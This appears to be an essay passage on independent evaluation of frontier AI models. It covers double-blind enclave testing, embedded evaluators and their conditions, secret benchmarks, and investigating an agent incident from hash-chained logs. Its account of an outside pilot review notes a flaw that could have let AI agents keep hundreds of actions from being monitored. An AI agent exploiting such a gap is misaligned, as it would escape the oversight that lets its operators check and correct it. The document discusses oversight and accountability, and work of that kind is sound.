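In 2024, Anthropic and AISI tested a double-blind evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the arrangement, which ran on OpenMined's PySyft software. AVERI used unreleased prompts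 from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and rules against logging had long protected outside evaluators' prompts. The enclave adds a technical safeguard, which matters most to evaluators who don't want to rely on promises. In this pilot, however, the tested company also owned the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep the company out.

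Keeping the weights secret also conflicts with Apollo's wish for access to a model's internal workings. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from ICML 2026, proposes an interface that would show evaluators selected internal signals without revealing the weights. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

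Using a trusted intermediary is simpler. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which organisations submit datasets or models and NIST runs the tests. The programme starts with large models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participants don't need cryptography to hide their data from each other, but they all have to trust NIST.

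Keeping a test's questions secret protects it against models that have seen the answers, but it also means that fewer people can find faulty questions. In October 2026, Scale AI and NIST's centre for AI evaluation, which the US government has renamed CAISSI, released a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive argues for keeping the data private on the grounds that models overfit to widely distributed tests. That is a good reason, but OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because people could read the problems. The holder of a secret test should therefore let a few experts from outside its team check the questions.

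### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for embedded evaluators. These are people from independent organisations who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in which they set five conditions:

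- Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only narrow categories of information, and only for a limited time.
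- The company does not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding does not depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that might do these evaluations, so they have an interest in the terms. But the conditions also protect readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a favourable report reflects a safe system or a restricted evaluator. The signatories see embedding as an addition to broader outside access, and cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms.

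An earlier pilot at OpenAI shows why such terms matter. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on devices that stayed there.

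They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. These terms fall well short of the letter's third condition. However, the pilot took place before the letter, and METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future.

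The pilot showed that the vulnerabilities existed in the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review. A safety case could therefore cite the pilot as evidence that outsiders had found flaws, but not that the current system works.

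Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. The statement "METR had access to our code" describes a working arrangement and doesn't support any safety claim by itself. The access becomes part of the evidence once the evaluators state which version they examined, what they tried, what they found and what they couldn't check.

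Access remains voluntary in the United States. At the end of September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that, without uniform rules, evaluators face possible conflicts of interest and companies much more powerful than they are. CNA reports that companies also have concerns, including that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals.

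Government testing can be just as hard to check. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, responds to an August Axios report that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary model testing. The commentary accepts keeping details secret if they could help attackers, but argues that the criteria and the definition of a covered model should be public. Without the criteria, an insurer can learn very little from a statement that a model passed, even if the testing was excellent.

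### Investigating an incident from run records

After an incident, an outside investigator may have to rely almost entirely on stored records. Suppose a cart enters an occupied aisle and nearly hits someone, and the insurer sends an investigator. The investigator can see in the logs which snapshot and prompt the agent was using, what it had read, and which tools it called and in what order. The investigator can also search logs from other shifts to count how often the agent did the same thing without anyone noticing.

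Other conclusions are harder to reach. The logs don't include a warning a staff member shouted across the aisle. The agent's written reasoning may help explain its choice, but it can leave out something that influenced it. The logs also can't show whether a clearer prompt would have prevented the incident. Testing that requires new runs with the same snapshot.

The investigator also needs to know whether the logs are complete. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. The operator could still cut off the end of the log undetected, unless it regularly sends the latest hash to somebody else. Neither measure reveals an agent that the operator never logged, so the investigator should also compare the logs with records from other systems, such as the carts' own movement data.
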